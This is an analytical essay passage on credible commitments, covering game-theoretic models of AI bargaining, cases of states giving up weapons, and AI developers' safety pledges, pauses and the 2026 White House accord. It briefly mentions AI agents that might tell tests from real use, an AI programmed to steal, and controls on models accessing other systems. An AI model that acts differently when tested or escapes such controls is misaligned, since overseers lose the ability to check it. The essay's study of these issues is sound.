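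An agent can also choose a policy in advance and follow it whatever it learns later, which decision theorists call being updateless. It can then ignore threats that arrive after it has chosen. But it has to choose the policy while still uncertain about other agents, and DiGiovanni argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that agents with sufficiently extreme preferences or prior beliefs might find the risk of conflict worth taking. He also doubts that advanced AIs will think similarly enough to settle on the same fair demand. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they notice.

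### Committing in stages

Agents don't have to choose between committing fully at once and waiting. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes two agents who will each eventually bargain through a program. The program reads the other agent's program and determines what to demand and what to do if the bargaining fails. Until both know which program the other has settled on, each agent can do any of the following:

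- rule out some programs and try to prove this to the other agent
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, for instance by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

An agent can therefore make a partial commitment early and leave the rest until it knows more. It might hand its later decisions to a successor with particular values, or publish rules of impartial bargaining that others can audit. It might also commit to refusing anything below a certain share. If two agents each refuse to accept less than 40% of a resource, they can still agree on any split between 40:60 and 60:40, but if each refuses to accept less than 60%, they can't agree on any split.

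DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, because each would first have to predict the other's program correctly. An agent may have good reason not to find out more before committing, as Bob's example shows. The other agent's past behaviour may not help much with the prediction either, since the stakes may have been lower and its views may have changed. Choices that are sensible given an agent's estimates can therefore go wrong, as they did for the drivers who each estimated a 10% risk. Each would have swerved had it known what the other was doing.

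DiGiovanni does not think such failures are inevitable. His model leaves out reputation because only two agents meet. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, which today's AI systems can't achieve. The model explains how very capable agents could fail to agree, but it is little help in estimating how often they would.

### When it helps to simulate the other player

Bob's reluctance to look raises the more general question of when it is useful to be able to predict another player. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to run the other's program and learn exactly what it will do.

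In their main example, an investor with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns $50,000, which the investor and the company share equally. But the company could have programmed it to steal all $150,000, so the investor keeps the money in the bank. The company then shares enough of the AI's code for the investor to test it at a cost of $7,000.

In the new equilibrium, the investor tests the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. The company programs it to steal 7% of the time. On average the investor gains $16,250 and the company $25,000, where before both gained nothing. If the test cost only $1,000, the investor would test just as often, but the company would steal only 1% of the time. The old equilibrium without trust still exists, so the two have to settle on the better one.

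Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works more generally. Suppose lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Then, under a mild condition on the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had without it. In the stag hunt, paying a player to simulate the other removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

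In Chicken, simulation can hurt the player who uses it. If A always simulates B and then makes its best reply, B goes straight and A swerves. A gets 1, its lowest equilibrium payoff in the original game. In a purely competitive game, by contrast, only the simulator can benefit.

Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose A invites B to join a start-up that would earn each of them 100, and B would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send A to prison, so A doesn't try. But if A can easily simulate B's choice of password, A will steal the money. B foresees this and never joins. Two rivals that open their systems to each other to prove their restraint could run into the same problem if the inspection also revealed how to attack them.

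These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate, that only one player can simulate the other, and that the simulated agent can't tell a test from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect the last of these to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

### Making a failed bargain cheaper

Parties that can't be sure of reaching a deal may still be able to limit the damage when they fail. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a form of mutual renunciation for this purpose. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the parties would have bargained.

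In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each lets an expert commission decide whether to demand the desert or yield. The table shows the payoffs to countries A and B.

| | Both demand | Only A demands | Only B demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both have armies** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Neither has an army** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

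If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each country therefore arms regardless of what the other does, and the commissions then play a version of Chicken in which war is the equivalent of a crash.

The governments could instead tell their commissions not to raise an army but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, perhaps by tying the commissioners' pay to these numbers. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. If only one commission demands the desert, its country still gets it. If both do, each country gets 1 instead of −3. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

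The commissions have to treat the clash as a war because otherwise both would always make the demand, and each country would get 1. A government that expected its rival to yield would reject that arrangement because it would expect to get 2 otherwise. Each government must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two main assumptions about the delegates. The first is that delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption is reasonable for software that maximises the numbers it receives, but it may fail for human commissioners, who might bargain more recklessly if they stood to lose only their pay than if they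 could start a war. The credibility problem also remains, because the governments must be able to see each other's instructions and be sure that the commissions will follow them.

The drivers in Chicken have no spare option like disarming, and if they play for themselves, nobody can instruct them to fear a harmless outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider and having the drivers write down "straight" or "swerve" instead of driving. If both write "straight", they take a safe outcome worth 6 in total but pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9 as before. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and would pay up to 0.67 for it if they think each driver writes "straight" one time in six. At that price, the drivers' average total rises from 5.33 to 6. However, if both had written "straight", they would much rather not pay, so someone would have to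 hold their money or force them to hand it over.

Even when safe improvements exist, the parties may not agree on which one to use. In the dispute over the desert, A could propose that a clash should count as a win for A, and B could propose the opposite. Both would prefer either rule to war, but they would have to bargain over which to adopt. Parties may also bargain harder because failure now does less harm. A government that knows there will be no war may appoint a more aggressive commission, and its rival may then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a party should make the same demands whether or not the other side joins, so that joining can't weaken the other side's position.

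*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that keep their original demands but propose a less destructive fallback if those demands conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each agent would choose to use such a program and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. The result depends on what agents believe about those who opt out. It also assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments.

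## States that gave up weapons without an enforcer

The two countries that wanted the same desert could read each other's instructions to their commissions and rely on the commissions to follow them. Real governments can rarely do either, and they have no higher authority to penalise a breach. Some have still given up weapons, and their experience is the closest available to a practical test of the theory.

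### Promising not to use future strength

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it privately knows about its own strength and resolve. But even two governments that knew everything about each other might fight if they couldn't commit to the settlement. Fearon thought other scholars had blamed the lack of an enforcer without explaining how it leads to war. He identified three ways it can, one of which involves a state that is growing stronger.

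Suppose a rising state and a declining state both claim land worth 100, of which 10 comes from this year's use and 90 from all later years. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance next year. The winner keeps the land for good, and war costs each side 10.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it gets 70 − 10 = 60 on average, and the rising state gets 30 − 10 = 20.
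2. Both would do better by dividing the land peacefully, for example 65 to 35.
3. Next year the remaining 90 is at stake, and a war would be worth only 27 − 10 = 17 to the declining state. The rising state can then leave it with 17 and keep the rest.
4. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state can therefore count on only 10 + 17 = 27 from peace.
5. Since 27 is less than 60, the declining state attacks now.

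If the rising state could bind itself to the 65–35 split, it would get 35 instead of 20. It may sincerely want to make that promise, but next year it will have the strength and the incentive to break it. The declining state attacks because of the peace terms it expects to face later, even if it doesn't fear invasion. Growth alone doesn't cause the war, since with these numbers the declining state would wait if its chance of winning next year were still above two-thirds.

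The second problem arises when striking first gives an advantage, and the third when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. A state that gives up a mountain pass, for example, will find the next demand harder to refuse. Powell (2006) argued that all three problems involve the same basic mechanism, and warned that "commitment problem" is only a label if it just means that states cannot bind themselves. Weapons are also a source of power, so a state that considers giving them up has to ask how much weaker it will be in later disputes, and whether it could get them back in time.

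### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and made neither step conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. His advisers considered biological weapons slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had reason to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, which makes this an easier case than a prisoner's dilemma.

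The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in the early 1970s, but outsiders could not tell whether it had destroyed everything. The step was also fairly easy to undo, since a country that keeps its scientists and a few samples can grow new stocks.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, could veto any action.

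The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

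The Soviet government got away with cheating for about 19 years. In the running example, the threat of ending cooperation deters a cheat who expects to go undetected for that long only if the cheat values each year more than 96% as much as the year before. If other governments had been able to treat the Sverdlovsk accident, six years into the cheating, as proof, the threshold would have been 89%. Even then, the obvious retaliation would have been for the United States to rebuild its germ arsenal, which it didn't want to do.

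The American renunciation of biological weapons wasn't visible enough to convince the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own until he toured their former sites in December 1991. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on mutual visits in 1992, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

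### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union also had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield or at sea, which no treaty limited. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

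The leaders signed nothing and arranged no inspections. Moving first was not very risky for Bush, because the United States kept its long-range nuclear weapons and could have put the stored naval weapons back on its ships. He also had little reason to keep the shells and short-range missiles, because the Soviet army was leaving eastern Europe and many of these weapons could have hit little outside Germany. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments worried that someone might steal Soviet weapons or seize control of them. Each side probably preferred a joint withdrawal to keeping its own weapons while the other withdrew. If so, they were in a stag hunt, in which one player can safely move first if the other can see the move.

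The United States finished dismantling its ground-launched warheads in 2003. Russia has said it has kept nearly all of its own promises, but American officials have maintained since 2004 that it has not, especially for its ground forces. In 1991, outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia now has about 1,794 warheads for its non-strategic forces, a reduction of at least 85%. They aren't very confident in this figure because nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers doesn't reveal the number of warheads.

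The reduction is impressive for an exchange of announcements, but they may not have caused all of it. Many of the weapons were ageing, and Russia had little money to maintain them in the 1990s. The lack of verification has also had a lasting effect. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno complained in February 2026 that Russia's superiority in tactical weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He criticised the last treaty on long-range weapons for leaving tactical weapons out.

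### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It had physical custody of them, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay for the disarmament.

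In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like those the United States gives its allies.

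The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Everyone could see that they were gone, and replacing them would have taken years. Trading warheads for fuel worked well because the parties could do it in batches, and either could stop if the other did. They could not trade Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders this way, because Ukraine would need Russia to keep it for as long as both countries existed, long after the last warhead had left.

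Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had made no promises. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. This was more than they had promised in Budapest, but it didn't prevent either attack.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. The invasion seems to support him, but Ukraine did not yet have a working deterrent. It would have needed to replace the launch controls and learn to maintain the warheads, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. Until it succeeded, Russia would have had a reason to attack before Ukraine grew stronger, as in the preventive war that Fearon describes.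 Ukraine's best option may have been to demand more for the weapons, perhaps including a real defence commitment, although it isn't clear anyone would have given one.

How Ukraine disposed of its weapons mattered too. Around 2000, it gave Russia several hundred Kh-55 cruise missiles to help pay its gas debts. Kristensen and colleagues cite British intelligence reports that Russia has since fired missiles of this type at Ukraine with the nuclear warheads removed. Ukraine could have given up the missiles without strengthening Russia if it had destroyed them instead.

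### Restraint after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. To check compliance, the two sides exchanged detailed data, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In some of these, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to protect secrets. A limit of 800 launchers, including those not in use, made it harder to expand quickly. Either side could withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger, so the treaty depended on both sides continuing to want it.

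Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the offer didn't include verification. President Donald Trump called it a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. The two sides had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. A Russian spokesman confirmed this, but American officials did not. The American official Christopher Yeaw later said the United States had rejected Putin's offer, and called New START a "bad deal".

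Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, nevertheless told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits, but only as long as the United States did. This resembles a conditional commitment, but Russia can change its policy at any time, and the United States can't inspect the weapons. The policy may also suit Russia for other reasons. Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports that some analysts think Russia wants to avoid paying for an arms race during its war in Ukraine.

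Russia seems to have kept roughly to the limits so far. Kristensen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it "appears to remain below the limits", but their estimates of 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines add up to 1,596, about 3% above the warhead limit of 1,550. Even before the treaty expired, the US government was confident only that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, and thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. Satellites and other outside evidence can probably rule out a large expansion, but not an excess of a few dozen warheads.

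The United States has made no promise to stay within the limits. It was probably within the limit of 1,550 warheads when the treaty expired. According to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian summary of another estimate by Kristensen's team, it then had about 1,370 warheads on long-range missiles. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, and the United States has far fewer than the 180 nuclear bombers that would have brought it to the limit. The United States also had about 1,930 warheads in storage, and DiNanno said the day after the treaty expired that it could use this reserve if the president ordered it.

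Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported a few days later that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. The report gave no totals, so it doesn't establish that the United States has exceeded any of the old limits. But the navy has the capacity to do so. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains that the navy had sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine to comply with the treaty, and that many of its missiles carried fewer warheads than they could.

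In July, Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported the Russian deputy foreign minister's view that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily. Later that month, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, also blamed Washington for the treaty's end. He told the Russian state news outlet Sputnik that the United States had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said their declaration would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

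Each side now holds back mainly because the other can respond to an expansion. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but would need months for its submarines and perhaps several years for all its land-based missiles. The United States would probably notice a large expansion well before Russia finished it. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States began to expand. Either side may still expand if it believes the other already has, or if it wants more weapons because of China.

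### What the states were relying on

The governments that kept their nuclear arsenals could tolerate considerable uncertainty about each other. The United States could still destroy the Soviet Union despite the secret germ programme, and a few hundred hidden tactical warheads would not have changed this. Such states may need to detect only breaches large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate. Ukraine, having given up its weapons, had no such margin. Its disarmament gave Russia strong reason to rely on it, but it got no comparable assurance in return.

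Governments also found it easiest to give up weapons that they didn't much want. The United States saw little use for germ weapons in 1969 or for nuclear artillery in 1991, so it needed little assurance before giving them up. The Soviet Union evidently valued germ weapons more, and it violated the convention it had signed. These cases therefore don't show that a promise would stop a government from building a weapon it thought decisive.

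Four cases are too few to separate the effects of inspection, retaliation and lack of interest, especially when three of them involve the same two nuclear powers. No state in these cases could have used another's restraint to make itself permanently safe from retaliation by a nuclear-armed rival. A government that believed it could do so would resemble Fearon's rising state, and its rival would have reason to act before that happened.

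## What AI developers have promised to forgo

An AI developer that promises to hold back is offering to delay the product it depends on for revenue, unlike a government that scraps weapons it hardly wants. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A delay of a few months could therefore be expensive unless rivals delay too. Developers have still made such promises since 2018, but most include a way out.

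### Early promises and their exits

OpenAI's Charter (2018) contains the most far-reaching of these promises. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that developers close to AGI would race each other and skip safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

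If rivals believed this promise, it would be useful to all of them, because the leading developer could take its time over the most dangerous steps while OpenAI helped it instead of overtaking it. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, so an outsider would find it very hard to prove a breach. In autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic clearly had the best model on offer. OpenAI kept competing, and it could fairly reply that having the best product doesn't put a company within two years of AGI. OpenAI's leaders can also revise the company's principles when they like. Altman published a new set in April 2026, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as more concerned with the present than the Charter.

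OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before releasing a model that has them. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risks had changed and concluding that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

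This exit could work as retaliation, since a rival that cuts corners loses some of its advantage if OpenAI then does the same. But OpenAI can retaliate this way only if it knows what safeguards its rivals use. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. That puts OpenAI in much the same position as the firms in Green and Porter's cartel.

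Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came closer to giving up an option. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, with only narrow exceptions, for example if another developer was already creating the same danger. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders mostly had to rely on what it published. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

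Anthropic had earlier changed a smaller promise in the policy. In 2023 it had committed to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publishing the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. A rival relying on the original commitment could easily have missed its removal, because the main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention it, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

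In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge itself in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. Chris Painter, of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

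Before the change, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared such commitments to the first rough version of a software product. He thought research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so he wanted companies to publish early policies, find the faults and keep improving them. He suggested that critics judge a policy less by its rigor than by how often the company revised it.

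A policy that Anthropic expects to rewrite seems a sensible way for the company to learn about risk, but it is of little use to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because the rival needs to know what Anthropic will do next year. Still, a promise to pause unilaterally was always likely to be fragile. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who has given up the option to defect while the other has kept it would want it back, and only Anthropic's own word prevented it from reclaiming that option.

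### Slowing down if the others do

Four months later, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so too, whereas its old pledge had depended on the state of its own safeguards. Quartz (2026) names the authors as Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, and offered treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

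No developer can yet breach this arrangement, because nobody has built the mechanism it depends on. Until someone does, Anthropic can continue at full speed without breaking its word. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, called it a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), another blog post, argued that a pause by competitors would suit a company that already earns billions, because it would go on earning them during the pause.

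If that last complaint is right, Anthropic's offer is more believable, since a company that would profit from a general pause has a reason to want one. Its rivals would still need to check that Anthropic had stopped, because it might profit even more if only they paused.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown. One version of the letter has 1,171 signatures, and Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, put the later total above 1,300. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter from their official accounts. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

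The letter's signers gave up nothing and didn't ask their employers to give up anything. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If the developers are in a stag hunt, a public list of names is an easy way to give them some of the assurance they need.

A promise to slow down works less well if people mean different things by it. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball said that he and most of the other signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". They want to prevent a large acceleration. A rival that expected progress to drop below its present speed could mistake this faster progress for cheating.

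Amodei proposed something more definite in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer admits outside evaluators with access close to an employee's.
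2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, giving up some secrecy but keeping the freedom to develop models as fast as it liked. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, also agreed that development needed to slow down. ABC News noted that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

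Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release broke no promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but it shows how little the company had ruled out. In October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors it would admit evaluators unilaterally but would go further only if the whole industry did. It also said it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

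METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had therefore been speeding up while asking for a slowdown. This is consistent with a stag hunt, in which it would sincerely prefer to slow down if others did too, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would do better to continue whatever others did.

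### The White House accord and an earlier set of promises

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review whether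 they are complying.

Companies can easily find out whether another company has hired an auditor by New Year's Day, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor sees everything it should. The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave, though it would face some embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. No company has to train a model later or more slowly to meet the published dates, so the accord is closer to an agreement on inspection than to a mutual renunciation.

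An earlier set of promises to the White House gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies each made up to eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

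Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without telling anyone. Silence about the security of model weights is especially understandable, because a company that explains its defences may help a thief. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise has only the same public evidence. The 2023 commitments were also fairly easy to keep, and none required a company to stop training a model. If companies gave so little proof of keeping these, a rival shouldn't assume they would do better with a promise that could lose them the lead.

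### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a unilateral delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

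Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead for Anthropic. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

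Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for work on safety, security and alignment. The rule addresses the feedback loop that worries Amodei most, in which each model speeds up the development of the next. But Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company gives up only two weeks of whatever advantage the new one offers.

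Amodei wants the law to require much more. He proposed that Congress make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, about four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has accepted alone. He also wants a public agency to set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching safeguards. A company that sincerely prefers mutual restraint might well behave like this, taking a small risk by itself and offering to give up more if everyone is bound.

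Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. According to techtrenches.dev, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. It would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only if disaster was close, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state safety laws, although an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. Under the essay's proposal, states could go further than federal law. Amodei may have changed his mind in the intervening weeks, but the essay named no bill that would put the longer wait into law.

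Amodei pointed to Anthropic's record as evidence that it makes sacrifices. In October he had written that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by doing so, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice because of circumstances outsiders may not notice. This is Hobbes's problem of telling a just man from a merely guiltless one. A rival needs to know why Anthropic held back before it can predict whether Anthropic will do so again.

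The stock market's reaction is inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which hardly suggests that investors saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice. But Anthropic joined widely followed share indexes at the close that day, which forced many funds to buy its shares, so part of the rise had nothing to do with the delay.

### Can outsiders see the delay?

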